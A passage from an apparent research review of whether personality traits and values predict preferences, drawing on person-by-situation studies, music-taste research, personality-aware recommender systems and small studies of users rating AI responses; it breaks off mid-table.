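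The children attended a treatment programme for behaviour problems, and none of them was choosing between two pieces of text, so the numbers don't transfer to AI. The method is more relevant, especially how the researchers chose their situations. Earlier studies had mostly used places and activities, such as the dining hall or woodworking. Mischel and Shoda's team instead asked children and staff to describe particular children, and noted the conditions they mentioned, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". The important features were whether an encounter was pleasant or unpleasant and whether it involved an adult or another child. Mischel and Shoda warn that researchers who define situations by features that don't matter to the people in them should expect to find no stable pattern. Defining a chatbot user's situation by a topic such as "history" may have the same problem as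 defining a child's by an activity such as woodworking. Whether the user is studying for an exam or reading for pleasure could easily matter more.

A study of 63 college students suggests how these patterns might affect questionnaires. Students who saw themselves as consistently conscientious were no more consistent across situations than the others. But the pattern of how their conscientiousness varied between situations was stable, with an average correlation near 0.5. Among students who saw themselves as inconsistent, that pattern had almost no stability. People who say "I'm always organised" may be thinking of how reliably they behave in each familiar setting. A person asked in general terms whether they like direct answers could do the same, and the score would not show which settings they had in mind.

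Funder accepts that such patterns exist but doubts that they are as useful as traits. They are hard to measure because they are what remains after researchers subtract each person's general tendency, and that remainder includes much of the error. Funder cites a 2008 analysis by Fournier, Moskowitz and Zuroff in which general dispositions had a stability of about 0.80 and individual patterns only about 0.30. It is also unclear when to stop dividing situations. If Mary is dominant at work but not at home, and at home she decides about money but not about dinner, each new distinction describes her more accurately but is less useful for predicting what she does in other situations.

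Learning a pattern also takes far more data than learning an average. If a new user's choices within one kind of task correlated 0.4 with each other, a system starting with no data on that user would need to observe five choices to reach a reliability of 0.77 for that kind of task, and 25 to reach it for five kinds.

### People, tasks and their combination

Psychologists divide the variation in behaviour into three parts, which correspond to different things a developer could learn. In this invented example, three users state how much detail they want, from 1 to 10, for three tasks:

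| | Fixing a fault | Learning a subject | Planning a trip | User's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 5 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| User B | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| User C | 1 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Task's average | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 |

The task averages range from 3 to 7. A developer could use these differences without knowing anything about the user, by making answers about faults short and lessons long. The users' averages range from 4 to 6, and a general trait score might predict these differences. The remaining variation is the interaction between person and situation. For example, User A wants the most detail in general but the least for trip planning. User A's average is 1 above the overall average, and the average for trip planning equals the overall average, so adding the two effects gives a prediction of 6. User A actually wants 4, so the interaction for that combination is −2.

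Averaging the squared effects of each part gives its share of the total variation. Here the tasks account for 57%, the users for 14% and the interaction for 29%. In real data, researchers need at least two observations of each user-task combination to separate the interaction from noise. This person-by-situation interaction differs from the trait-by-response interaction that targeting requires. A user who prefers more detail in every task shows no person-by-situation interaction, but a trait that predicted that preference could still help a system choose between responses.

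Lakey (2016), in *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation*, collects estimates of the three shares from many areas of psychology:

| Measure | People | Situations | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, 22 samples | 8% | 7% | 17% |
| Big Five behaviour, Dutch and Italian students | about 12% | about 12% | about 12% |
| Big Five behaviour, Dutch students, with reports by peers | about 20% | about 12% | about 20% |
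| How supportive someone finds a particular person | 27% | 7% | 62% |

For the Big Five, the interaction is about as large as the differences between people that the questionnaires aim to measure. Most of the variation in the first two rows, and nearly half in the third, falls outside all three parts. Some of that is measurement error. The shares also depend on which situations the researchers included. Comparing only parties and funerals would increase the share for situations, while comparing only programming questions in a study of AI would reduce the share for tasks.

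The row on support comes closest to judging help from an assistant. The "situations" there are other people, such as relatives, coaches or clinical mentors, and the raters mostly disagree about who is supportive. Personalisation relies on this kind of disagreement. But a mentor may treat one trainee better than another, which would count as interaction even if both trainees wanted the same treatment. Two users judging the same AI answer read the same text, so the share due to interaction could be much smaller for AI answers.

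### How one user's requests vary

Gârbacea argues that preferences among AI responses depend heavily on the task. People may want brevity from a summary and elaboration from a story, and someone who likes directness in one context may prefer caution in another. Urgency, stress and the importance of a decision could also change what the same user wants. This is plausible and matches what psychologists have found about behaviour in general, but the position paper offers no new measurements of how much any user's preferences change.

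In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) studied users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a request to two language models and vote for the better answer. From a public dataset of 13,383 users, they selected the 115 who had voted at least 25 times and used software to group their requests by topic. These users had made an average of 59 different requests each. One user's requests formed only four main clusters, largely about history, government and civilisation, while another's covered more than 20 topics.

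A system serving the second user would therefore choose responses across a very wide range of subjects, but the data don't show whether that user wanted anything different from one subject to the next. To compare users, the researchers averaged each person's mix of topics over all their requests. These averages show what people ask about, but not which answers they prefer on each topic. Topic is also an imperfect guide to purpose. A person may ask about one subject for several reasons, or ask about 20 subjects and want a short, plain answer every time.

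Variation in topics also makes it harder to interpret differences between users. Gârbacea and colleagues ranked the models separately for each user and compared these rankings with the overall ranking. The average correlation was 0.43 when they used Elo ratings, a method from chess, and only 0.04 when they used the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each model's strength from all of a user's votes at once. They conclude that people's preferences differ greatly. Some of the difference must be noise, because 20 models form 190 possible pairs and a typical user had made only a few dozen requests. Some may come from the topics. A historian and a programmer could want the same qualities in an answer and still rank the models differently if one model is better at history and another at code. A system could handle this kind of difference by reading the request.

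Smartphone records offer some evidence that patterns of digital behaviour are stable. *Behavioral Consistency in the Digital Age* compared daily profiles of how often and how long 780 people used each app, drawn from 28,692 days of data. Profiles from the same person were much more alike than profiles from different people. A model trained on six days of use identified the right person out of 780 from later data in 35.8% of cases using how often they opened each app, and in 38.5% using how long they spent on it. Random guessing would succeed about 0.1% of the time. App use doesn't reveal what people want from an AI response, but these results suggest that a week of records can capture much that is distinctive about a person without a questionnaire.

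A direct test would have the same people compare short answers with long ones, or warm answers with plain ones, across several kinds of task, with repeats within each kind. This could be a diary study in which people judge answers to requests they have just made. The repeats would measure noise, so researchers could tell whether a user's preferences really change between kinds of task. Adding a personality or value inventory would show which part of the variation its scores predict. Studies of only one task can't separate a general preference from one specific to that task. In research on Keirsey's temperaments, users' ratings did depend partly on the task.

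### What a general score could still contribute

The strongest practical reason to use traits is to set defaults. A developer often has to choose an initial setting that will apply to hundreds of requests, and traits are best at predicting a person's long-run average. A small advantage on each request could add up, just as traits that correlate modestly with single acts can correlate substantially with outcomes that build up over years, such as career success.

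How much a default helps depends on what the system already does with the task. In the invented example, suppose the system starts from each task's average and then adjusts for the user's average. The adjustment brings the answer closer to what users A and C want when they are fixing a fault or learning a subject, but moves it further away when they are planning a trip. Overall, it removes a third of the squared error that the task averages leave, assuming each user's average is known exactly. A trait score that correlated 0.4 with those user averages would account for only about 2% of all the variation in the table.

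Broad traits have another advantage at the cold start. Funder points out that a narrow description such as "dominant in business meetings" predicts little beyond dominance in business meetings, whereas a broad trait predicts behavior in situations nobody has yet observed. A record of what a user wants from code reviews may be useless when they first ask about a bereavement. Developers can use a trait score to make a guess, but they would have to check whether it works better than the answer most people prefer for that kind of request.

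Traits might also predict how a person's wishes change with the situation. Anxious users might want the same answers to trivia questions as everybody else but more reassurance about a medical symptom. Neuroticism would then predict preferences weakly on average but strongly for some requests. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system similarly uses only the values that a model classifies as relevant to the request. To test this, researchers would have to show that the link between a trait and the preferred response differs between tasks, which takes more data than showing that the link exists. Funder notes that robust, replicable interactions between persons and situations have been difficult to find, so a difference that appears in one study needs confirmation with new users and new requests.

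## Surveys and listening records that link traits and values to taste

Choosing between two AI answers is partly a matter of taste, and psychologists have compared musical taste with personality more often than any other kind. They have surveyed hundreds of thousands of people about the music they like and, more recently, matched personality scores to listening records. Some of the links they found are well established, but nearly all are small.

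### Small links that replicate

In *Can personality traits predict musical style preferences?*, Schäfer and Mehlhorn (2017) pooled nearly 30 studies. They grouped music into five styles: mellow, unpretentious (such as country), sophisticated (such as classical), intense (such as rock) and contemporary (such as rap). For each style, they averaged the correlations with each of the Big Five traits and with sensation seeking, an appetite for new and intense experiences. Only six of the 30 averages reached 0.1, and the mean was 0.058.

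In *Associations between musical preferences and personality in female secondary school students*, Ruth and Müllensiefen (2020) report significant correlations between traits and musical preferences, mostly between 0.10 and 0.21. Among the Big Five, openness had the strongest links, at 0.21 with sophisticated music, 0.16 with mellow and 0.12 with intense. Extraversion correlated 0.12 with contemporary music and agreeableness 0.10 with unpretentious music, while conscientiousness and neuroticism had no significant links. Results differed from study to study. Schäfer and Mehlhorn conclude that personality barely accounts for differences in musical taste, and suggest that what people use music for may explain more.

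Greenberg, Wride and colleagues (2022) seem to reach a different conclusion in *Universals and Variations in Musical Preferences*. They studied 356,649 people on six continents and found that the links between traits and taste were largely consistent across countries. In one part of the study, participants rated 23 genres and completed the Ten-Item Personality Inventory, according to the University of Cambridge's *Musical preferences unite personalities worldwide*.

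A link between personality and musical taste can be consistent across countries and still be weak. The press release *Musical preferences unite personalities worldwide, new study finds* (2022) reports, for example, that Ed Sheeran's "Shivers" is as likely to appeal to extraverts in the UK as to extraverts in Argentina or India. This compares extraverts with other extraverts, but a developer would need to know how much more they like the song than introverts do. If 55% of the more extraverted half and 45% of the less extraverted half liked it in every country, the pattern would be universal, but the correlation would be only 0.10.

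In samples this large, even a very weak correlation can be statistically significant. The first of Greenberg and colleagues' two studies had 284,935 participants, enough for a correlation of 0.004 to pass the usual test. In small samples, real correlations can fail it. Ruth and Müllensiefen played 25 short clips to 264 pupils at a British girls' school and did not replicate any of the significant correlations from the meta-analysis. But with so few people, a true correlation of 0.12 would fail the test about half the time. The pupils' correlation between openness and sophisticated music was 0.11, which was in the expected direction but not significant.

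Differences in method probably explain some of the inconsistency between studies. Greenberg and colleagues asked people in different countries the same questions, whereas some studies in the meta-analysis asked about genre names, which people interpret differently, and others played excerpts. Ruth and Müllensiefen compare the meta-analysis with a 2018 study by Nave and colleagues, in which 22,252 people rated excerpts. Openness again correlated with a preference for sophisticated music, at 0.16, but extraversion correlated with a preference for unpretentious music rather than for contemporary music, as it had in the meta-analysis. The link between openness and sophisticated music is therefore the best supported.

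The link between openness and taste is also the least surprising, because openness includes an interest in art. North makes this point in *Individual Differences in Musical Taste*, a survey of 36,518 people in which the trait item most closely related to taste was "uncreative–creative". Personality, self-esteem, age, sex and income together typically explained only 2–5% of the variation in how much people liked a style. Age, sex and income were each more closely related to taste than any of the five traits. That comparison is somewhat biased against personality, because North measured each trait with a single item, while people can report their age almost without error.

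### From what people say to what they play

In these surveys, as in Fleeson and Gallagher's studies, self-image can inflate the links, because someone who likes to seem cultured may exaggerate both their curiosity and their love of jazz. Listening records avoid this problem for taste, because they show what people played.

Melchiorre and Schedl (2020), in *Personality Correlates of Music Audio Preferences for Modelling Music Listeners*, used records from Last.fm, a service that logs what its users play. They started with 1,470 people and 35 million plays, and kept the 1,346 users whose data were good enough. For each user, they calculated the average, spread and skew (how lopsided the distribution was) of 12 track features, such as tempo, loudness and energy. After correcting for the large number of tests, they found what they call weak or medium correlations between several of these measures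 and the Big Five. They suggest using such links to recommend music to new users, but left testing that to future work.

The most optimistic results come from Spotify. In *Just the Way You Are*, Anderson, Gil and colleagues (2021) followed 5,808 users, who played 17.6 million songs over three months, or about 3,000 each. They trained a model to predict each user's Big Five scores from 211 measures of mood, genre, listening habits and demographics. They report moderate to high accuracy and argue, contrary to the meta-analysis, that personality is important to musical taste.

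*Smartphone Sensing for the Ecologically Valid Assessment of Individual Differences* (Sust, 2024) reports correlations between predicted and self-reported personality scores ranging from 0.26 for agreeableness to 0.37 for emotional stability. Age and gender were among the strongest predictors of every trait except openness. Both are related to personality and to music, so the model could have got part of its accuracy by using them directly, and it is unclear how much came from the music.

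Sust tried a similar prediction without demographics, using music-listening records from 330 people's phones. The 844 measures covered the sound of the songs, their lyrics and how much people listened. They predicted only openness better than chance. The sample was much smaller than Spotify's, so weaker links to the other traits could have gone undetected.

| Study | People | What the model used | Correlation between predicted and measured traits |
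|---|---|---|---|
| Nave and colleagues | 22,252 | Ratings of excerpts | About 0.11 to 0.16 |
| Ruth and Müllensiefen | 264 | Ratings of 25 excerpts | Up to about 0.25 |
| Anderson and colleagues | 5,808 | Streaming records and demographics | 0.26 to 0.37 |
| Sust | 330 | Phone listening records | Better than chance for openness only |

The figures in the first two rows are square roots of the share of variation that the models explained.

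Anderson and colleagues' Spotify results conflict less with Schäfer and Mehlhorn's meta-analysis than they appear to. The meta-analysis averaged correlations between one trait and one style, while the Spotify model combined many measures. Nine uncorrelated measures that each correlated 0.1 with a trait would together correlate 0.3 with it. A trait can therefore be detectable in three months of listening even if it is only weakly related to any one measure of that listening.

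### Why it is easier to infer a trait than to predict a choice

The models in the table infer personality from music. A developer using a questionnaire has to do the reverse and predict a choice from a trait, which is much harder even if the underlying link is the same.

Suppose that people who score high on some trait play upbeat songs 53% of the time, and people who score low play them 47% of the time. A system that knows a user's group would correctly guess whether their next song is upbeat 53% of the time, no matter how many songs it guesses. A system that instead guesses the group from the songs would also be right 53% of the time after one song, but about 73% of the time after 100 songs and about 97% after 1,000, because each song adds a little evidence about the trait.

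Real models stay far below 97% because people with the same trait score differ in taste for other reasons, such as age and friends. Observing more songs doesn't average out those differences.

Predicting traits from listening records and predicting taste from traits give different results, even though a correlation is the same in both directions. An extraversion score predicts the output of Anderson and colleagues' model as well as that output predicts extraversion. But the output is a combination of measures that an algorithm selected and weighted to match the trait. A recommender instead has to predict which song someone wants next.

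Greb, Steffens and Schlotz (2019), in *Modeling Music-Selection Behavior in Everyday Life*, studied individual choices directly. For ten days, 119 people received 14 smartphone prompts a day asking whether they were listening to music. If they were, they rated the music on eight scales, such as slow to fast and sad to happy, and reported what they were doing and why they were listening. The researchers analysed 2,674 occasions on which participants had chosen the music themselves.

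On average, differences between people accounted for only 16% of the variation in the music they chose. The other 84% was between occasions for the same person, and includes noise in the ratings. None of the Big Five scores, from a 120-item questionnaire, helped predict the choices. With 119 people, the study could easily have missed a weak effect, but a fixed trait score can predict only the differences between people, so it could explain at most that 16%. If a trait correlated 0.37 with people's average on one of the scales, matching the best result from Spotify, it would correlate only about 0.15 with a single choice (0.37 × √0.16) and explain about 2% of the variation.

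Sust found much the same in a second study, which combined two weeks of phone records from 110 people with reports of their mood. Across 1,631 listening sessions, personality and mood together explained very little of the variation in how positive or energetic the music was. The only significant link was that people played slightly more energetic songs when they felt more active. Sust advises caution because the sample was small.

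The purpose of listening predicted much more. Greb and colleagues' participants chose faster, happier and more exciting songs when they wanted music to move to or to lift their energy, and slower, more complex songs when they wanted intellectual stimulation. These purposes also accounted for much of the situation's effect, as when people doing different activities wanted different things from the music.

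### Values and musical taste

There is much less evidence on Schwartz values and taste. Manolios, Hanjalic and Liem (2019), in *The Influence of Personal Values on Music Taste*, interviewed 22 people using laddering, a marketing technique. The interviewer asks what kind of music someone likes and why it matters to them, then keeps asking why each answer matters until the person names a basic value or can't go further. For example, someone might say that they like calm music because it relaxes them, and that relaxing matters because it keeps them healthy.

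The interviews produced 481 such chains, of which 178 (37%) ended in a value. Another 241 (50%) stopped at a consequence, such as an emotion. The researchers sorted the values mainly into Schwartz's broad groups, adding art and social connection. Openness to change came up most often, in 15 of the 22 interviews. It tended to go with a liking for diverse and complex music, which resembles the link between the openness trait and a liking for sophisticated music.

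The interviews show that people can connect their taste to their values when someone keeps asking them why. Nobody completed a value questionnaire, and the researchers didn't test whether values predict which music a person likes. Some of the participants' chains of reasons suggest that prediction would be difficult. Participants often wanted music that made them feel emotions, which some linked directly to openness to change and others linked, through relaxation, to conservation. These values are opposite each other in Schwartz's circle, so people with opposing priorities might want the same song.

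Manolios and colleagues also expect people with different tastes to share values. They suggest that when a recommender offers something outside a listener's usual taste, it could explain how the music relates to a value the listener holds. The explanation would serve to make the suggestion more acceptable, which doesn't require using values to predict what the listener would have chosen.

Later work has looked at the songs themselves. In *Towards Estimating Personal Values in Song Lyrics*, Demetriou, Kim and colleagues (2024) propose that a listener's reaction may depend on how well the values in the lyrics match their own. To make this testable, they set out to develop a way to measure the values in lyrics. *Soundscapes of Morality* examines moral values, which differ from Schwartz's personal goals, and describes their connection with music as also less studied. No research on Schwartz values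 and music appears to match the scale of the meta-analysis or the Spotify study.

### From songs to answers

The difference between inferring a trait and predicting a choice should also apply to AI. Being able to infer a user's personality from their chat history doesn't mean that personality helps a system choose the next answer. The system could use the past choices in that history directly.

Correlations between traits and preferences may not be the same size for AI answers as for music, because people judge the two differently. A song mainly has to be enjoyable, but an answer also has to be correct and useful, and most people want that whatever their personality. If one of two answers contains a mistake that users notice, nearly all of them will prefer the other. When most users agree, their traits can do little to change the decision, as in the earlier example in which 70% of users preferred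 the same style. Music is a closer comparison when two answers are equally accurate and complete and differ only in tone or length.

Even then, the correlations could be weaker or stronger than in music. Openness is linked to liking sophisticated music partly because both involve an interest in art, and no Big Five trait has such an obvious connection with a preference for bullet points. But a chatbot's answer is part of a conversation, and agreeableness describes how people treat one another, so agreeableness could well correlate more strongly with wanting a warm answer than with liking country music.

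## Tests of personality data in recommender systems

Recommender systems suggest songs, films or products from a catalogue, so their developers need to predict a person's next choice, which most studies of musical taste did not test. Dhelim, Aung and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Personality-Aware Recommendation Systems*, write that adding personality solves the cold-start problem. Karumur, Nguyen and Konstan (2016), in *Exploring the Value of Personality in Predicting Rating Behaviors*, concluded that earlier work had left the field with "no substantial demonstrated impact". The tests support a narrow version of the survey's claim. Trait scores help when the system knows nothing else about a user, but their advantage can disappear once the system has recorded a single preference.

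### How trait scores enter a recommender

The classic method is collaborative filtering, which predicts what a user will like from the ratings of people with similar taste. The system correlates the user's ratings with everyone else's, using the items that both people have rated, and keeps the users with the highest correlations as "neighbours". To predict the user's rating of a new item, it calculates how far each neighbour rated the item above or below that neighbour's average. It averages these differences, giving more weight to neighbours with higher correlations, and adds the result to the user's average.

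This fails for a new user, who has no ratings to correlate. The usual remedy is to look for neighbours with similar trait scores instead. Dhelim, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Big-Five, MPTI, Eysenck or HEXACO*, combine the two kinds of similarity:

similarity = α × trait similarity + (1 − α) × rating similarity

The weight α is 1 when the system has only trait scores, and falls as the system collects ratings. In the invented example below, a new user has completed a Big Five questionnaire scored from 1 to 7, and the system predicts their rating of a film that three other users have rated on a scale of 1 to 5.

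| | O | C | E | A | N | Trait similarity to new user | Average rating | Rating of the film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New user | 7 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 | | | ? |
| User A | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.97 | 3.5 | 5 |
| User B | 6 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 | 4 | 3.5 |
| User C | 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 3 | −0.60 | 3 | 2 |

The system keeps A and B as neighbours and drops C. User A rated the film 1.5 above their own average and B rated it 0.5 below theirs, so the weighted average is (0.97 × 1.5 − 0.60 × 0.5) / (0.97 + 0.60), or about 0.7. The new user has no average yet, so the system adds 0.7 to the overall average of 3.5 and predicts 4.2. Without the trait scores, it would have to weight the three users equally. Their differences from their own averages (+1.5, −0.5 and −1) sum to zero, so the prediction would be 3.5.

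Suppose the new user then rates several films, still averaging 3.5, and these ratings correlate 0.8 with B's and −0.2 with A's. If α is 0.5, the combined similarities are 0.70 for B and 0.38 for A, and the prediction drops to 3.7. If the system ignores personality, only B is a neighbour and the prediction is 3.0. The trait scores make the prediction worse in this case because A is closer than B to the new user in personality but not in taste.

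Correlating trait scores in this way also compares only the shape of two profiles. Someone who scores 7, 6, 5, 6 and 5 on the five traits has a similarity of 1 with someone who scores 3, 2, 1, 2 and 1, although they differ by four points on every trait. Some systems avoid this by measuring the distance between scores. Many systems also rely on rather noisy scores from short questionnaires. The survey by Dhelim and colleagues lists the questionnaires behind 38 systems, 17 of which used forms with ten items or fewer.

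### What the scores add before and after the first like

In 2011, Rong Hu and Pearl Pu added similarity in personality traits to a music recommender. For users who had given 2, 5 or 10 ratings, the combined system made better predictions than one using ratings alone. But the study had only 111 users. With so few people to compare, a recommender will often find no one with similar ratings, so almost any additional information could help.

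Fernández-Tobías, Braunhofer and colleagues (2016) ran a far larger test in *Alleviating the New User Problem in Collaborative Filtering by Exploiting Personality Information*. Their data came from myPersonality, a Facebook app whose users took Big Five questionnaires of 20 to 336 items and shared their likes. The researchers used about 5 million likes from 159,551 people for 16,303 books, films and musical items. They tested their system on people with at least 20 likes in a category, which left 1,208 for books, 26,951 for films and 43,702 for music. For each test user, they hid all the likes, then revealed them one at a time to see how the predictions improved.

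The researchers used matrix factorisation, a form of collaborative filtering that learns a short list of numbers for each user and each item instead of looking for individual neighbours. It predicts that people will like the items whose numbers best match their own. The researchers added a list for each of 25 personality categories, five per trait, so that the model could predict someone's likes from their traits alone. They scored its top ten suggestions by mean average precision, which is higher when the suggestions include more of the likes hidden from the model and rank them nearer the top.

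For users with no likes, the model with personality data scored 64% higher for books and 94% higher for music than a list of the most popular items. The gain for films was apparently about 6%, the lowest figure in the paper's summary. Once the system knew one like, Fernández-Tobías and colleagues found no difference in accuracy from adding personality data, which took a questionnaire of at least 20 questions to collect, and they still found none at ten likes.

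The comparison for users with no likes is fair, because showing everybody the most popular items is like giving everybody the most popular answer. The researchers also restricted the catalogue to popular items, which they note may favour that baseline. But they did not compare personality with age and gender, which could account for part of the gain, as in the Spotify study.

Weak links between traits and musical taste can still produce a gain of 94%, because most people like only a tiny fraction of a large catalogue, and a weak link can change a small probability a lot in relative terms. Suppose 2% of users like a certain band, and liking it correlates 0.07 with openness. By the formula used earlier for two styles of answer, about 3% of the more open half like the band and 1% of the less open half. If 50% of users liked it, the same correlation would give 53.5% and 46.5%. Absolute scores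 in the Facebook test were indeed very low, between 0.009 and 0.015 on a scale where 1 would be perfect, even after the system had asked completely new users about five items.

Some of those low scores are due to how offline tests work. If the system recommends a band that the user loves but never liked on Facebook, the test counts the suggestion as a mistake. Fernández-Tobías and colleagues therefore call for tests with live users.

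They also tested what personality data adds when the system knows what someone likes in another category, which is close to a test of incremental validity. The gains below are for users with no likes in the category the system is predicting.

| Category predicted | Known likes | Gain from adding personality |
|---|---|---|
| Books | Films | None |
| Books | Music | 13.2% |
| Films | Books | 12.2% |
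| Films | Music | 5% |
| Music | Films | 16.7% |
| Music | Books | Minimal |

Personality data still helped in most cases when the system already had a user's likes, but usually by much less than when it had no other data about the user, where the gain was 64% for books and 94% for music. The most accurate system for films combined personality with music likes, while the most accurate one for books used film likes alone.

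A developer could also use personality to decide which items to ask a new user about. When Fernández-Tobías and colleagues chose five items per person this way, they collected an average of 0.14 to 0.17 likes, depending on the category. A method that mostly asked about the most popular items collected 0.13 to 0.16. The personality-based method led to significantly more accurate recommendations only for music.

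### Scores inferred from reviews

Few shops can expect customers to fill in a questionnaire, so many researchers infer traits from what people write or do. In *Improving Recommendation Systems with User Personality Inferred from Product Reviews*, Lu and Kan (2023) took reviews by Amazon customers who had reviewed at least ten products and sent them to Receptiviti, a commercial service that estimates Big Five scores from text. They also used ratings from MovieLens, a film recommender, by users who had completed a personality questionnaire.

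Lu and Kan added personality scores to a 2017 recommender that uses a small neural network. For comparison, they ran the same network with random personality labels and with the same label for everyone. This was a good precaution, because adding any input changes the network and might improve its predictions even if the input is meaningless. They report that personality improved performance by 3–28%.

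The table compares the network that gave everyone the same label with the best of three versions that used real scores. The hit rate is how often an item the user had chosen appeared in the top ten suggestions. The ranking score (NDCG) also increases the closer the item is to the top of the list.

| Data | Users | Items | Source of traits | Hit rate | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products | 991 | 85 | Reviews | 0.975 → 0.977 | 0.662 → 0.848 |
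| Music | 1,791 | 8,895 | Reviews | 0.340 → 0.348 | 0.167 → 0.189 |
| Films | 678 | 21,776 | Questionnaire | 0.777 → 0.805 | 0.502 → 0.511 |

The 28% improvement was in the ranking score for beauty products, where the catalogue had only 85 items and the right one was nearly always in the top ten anyway. For films, the only data with questionnaire scores, the hit rate rose by 2.8 percentage points. If each user counted once, that is about 19 more people out of 678. The gain depended on how the network used the scores. The version that fed in all five trait scores directly had a hit rate of 0.758, which is worse than using no personality information. With three versions and differences this small, the best one could easily come out ahead by luck.

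It is also unclear how well the inferred scores measure personality. Two graduate students read reviews by the customers with the most extreme scores and judged that about 80% matched the inferred trait, but nobody compared the scores with a questionnaire. The service rated one customer whose review began "Love this shampoo!" as highly extraverted, and another who wrote "my wife loves it" as highly agreeable. Such scores could reflect what people buy and for whom as much as their personality. Lu and Kan describe combining all of a customer's suitable reviews, so the scores may even contain information about the purchases that the recommender had to predict.

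Inferred scores are also of little use at the cold start, when a system has no data on a user. As with chat histories, a system that has ten of a customer's reviews could use the purchases behind them directly. The method in *Implicit acquisition of user personality for augmenting movie recommendations* (2015) infers traits from how people use a film site. Its recommendations were more accurate than those of related methods, but it also needs a record of behaviour first. Inferred traits could help a new user only if the text or behaviour came from somewhere else, such as a social network.

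Yakhchi, Ghafari and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling the Analysis of Personality Aspects in Recommender Systems*, tested Hu and Pu's method on 2,000 Amazon customers, using traits inferred from the words in their reviews. The method's average error was 2.43, compared with 2.20 for predicting each customer's own average rating. The numbers are hard to trust as evidence of a failure to replicate, which is what they look like, because the reported average error for random guessing was 6.59, which is impossible on a five-star scale. Yakhchi and colleagues' own system had the lowest error, 0.85, but it also used a measure of each customer's expertise, so it is unclear how much personality contributed.

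These tests don't support the general claim, made in both papers by Dhelim and colleagues, that personality-aware systems outperform conventional ones. The clearest advantage is over recommending the most popular items to users with no history. Claims about users with some history rest mostly on small samples or on personality scores inferred from that history. Hu and Pu had 111 users, and Fernández-Tobías and colleagues mention studies with 52 and about 100. Researchers who propose a new method also have an incentive to report the version and the measure that make it look best.

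The baselines are also dated. Lu and Kan tested only one basic network and suggest trying more advanced ones. A better recommender extracts more information from the same ratings, which would probably leave less for personality data to add.

### What users of a live recommender did

Karumur and colleagues looked for the kinds of film where personality makes a difference, whereas offline tests measure whether a whole system improves. Using 985,918 ratings from 1,840 MovieLens users who had completed a questionnaire based on the Ten-Item Personality Inventory, they compared users who scored very high on each trait with those who scored very low.

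They first compared the two groups' film ratings across 510 combinations of trait, genre, popularity and general reputation. After correction for the number of tests, eight differences were significant, all for agreeableness. Highly agreeable users rated certain groups of films, such as popular and well-rated children's films, 0.4 to 0.6 stars higher than less agreeable users did. Across all films the difference was only 0.08 stars, so a general tendency to rate generously doesn't fully explain the larger differences. But the low-agreeableness group had only 65 people, and the largest of 510 measured differences will tend to overstate the true ones.

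The second comparison looked at which genres people watched, judging by the films they had rated. Traits other than agreeableness mattered here, but the differences were small. The largest was for drama, whose share of rated films was 4 percentage points higher among very open users than among the least open. The other significant differences were 1 or 2 points. Karumur and colleagues call such effects substantial, because genre shares don't vary much between users. Romance makes up 4% of the films for a user at the 25th percentile and 7% for one at the 75th, so a 2-point difference is large by comparison. But a difference of that size is much less useful for picking a film. If drama made up 22% of one group's films and 18% of the other's, a system guessing whether a user's next film would be a drama should guess no for both groups.

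*Personality, User Preferences and Behavior in Recommender systems* also studied 1,840 MovieLens users and found that traits were related to whether newcomers stayed and how intensively they used the site. This may well be useful to a company, but it doesn't help the system choose between two films.

Personality may be more useful for shaping a list of recommendations as a whole. In a six-month experiment on a live film recommender, more than 1,800 users judged lists that varied in diversity, popularity or serendipity (roughly, how pleasantly surprising the films were), then took the Ten-Item Personality Inventory. Users with different traits preferred different levels of these qualities (a trait-by-response interaction). Their ratings of individual films did not reveal these preferences, so ordinary collaborative filtering misses them.

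Users in the experiment couldn't tell medium from high levels of diversity or serendipity. The researchers also excluded the many users whose lists missed the intended level, which left 308 of 532 in the analysis of serendipity. They didn't test whether fitting lists to people's traits raised satisfaction, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

Smaller studies of diversity have had mixed results. In one study of 103 people, more conscientious participants preferred more varied lists, while more agreeable participants preferred a middling level of variety. Tintarev, Dennis and Masthoff asked people to choose recommendations for someone described as high or low in openness. The description didn't affect how much variety participants provided overall, although they tended to give recipients described as open a wider range of genres. The study measured what people think others would like, which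 may differ from what open people choose for themselves.

### From a catalogue to newly written answers

Collaborative filtering relies on many people having reacted to the same items. Thousands of Facebook users had liked the same bands, so the system could learn which bands appealed to people with a given personality. A chatbot usually writes a new answer for each request, and nobody else has rated it. To learn from other users, the system would have to describe answers by recurring features, such as length, warmth or the number of examples, and learn who prefers which. Those descriptions would also introduce errors. Preferences for diverse or surprising lists are therefore a closer parallel to preferences for AI responses than preferences for particular films are, because lists can be diverse or surprising even when the items change.

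Large relative gains are also much less likely when there are few options. Adding personality data nearly doubled a very low score for music recommendations because the system was picking ten items from thousands. If a chatbot chooses between two answers, always giving the more popular kind is right at least half the time, so even perfect knowledge of the user could at most double its accuracy. A correlation of 0.07 would add only a few percentage points.

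On the other hand, trait scores might stay useful for longer with a chatbot than they did on Facebook. A recommender can infer a good deal about someone's taste from one liked band, because it has data on what thousands of the band's other fans like. Choosing a short answer once reveals less, since the person may have been in a hurry or asking an easy question. A chatbot might need many such choices to learn as much about a user as a recommender learns from one like. Until then, a trait score could still help, provided that traits predict preferences among answers at all.

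## Studies that measure users' traits and record which responses they prefer

In a handful of studies, researchers gave people a questionnaire, asked them to judge AI responses, and checked whether people with different scores preferred different responses. The researchers did not tailor the responses to any user's personality. The two studies that report the sharpest differences between personalities had 32 and 10 participants. In the two largest studies, people with different traits mostly favoured the same responses, although only one of these tested for an interaction between traits and responses, which would be needed to justify targeting responses by personality.

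### Opposite favourites in small samples

*Personality Matters* (Yunusov, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a link between users' temperaments and the model they preferred. The study recruited 32 university students, eight from each of Keirsey's four temperaments: Rationals (analytical), Idealists (imaginative and driven by values), Guardians (responsible and careful about detail) and Artisans (adaptable and practical). Half of each group used GPT-4 and half used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without being shown which model they had. Each student used the model to answer questions about a loan dataset, write poems, improve an email and identify a lost city. After each task, they rated the model's helpfulness from 1 to 5.

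Across all the students, the two models had nearly the same average rating. But Rationals rated GPT-4 higher, and Idealists rated Claude higher:

| Temperament | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
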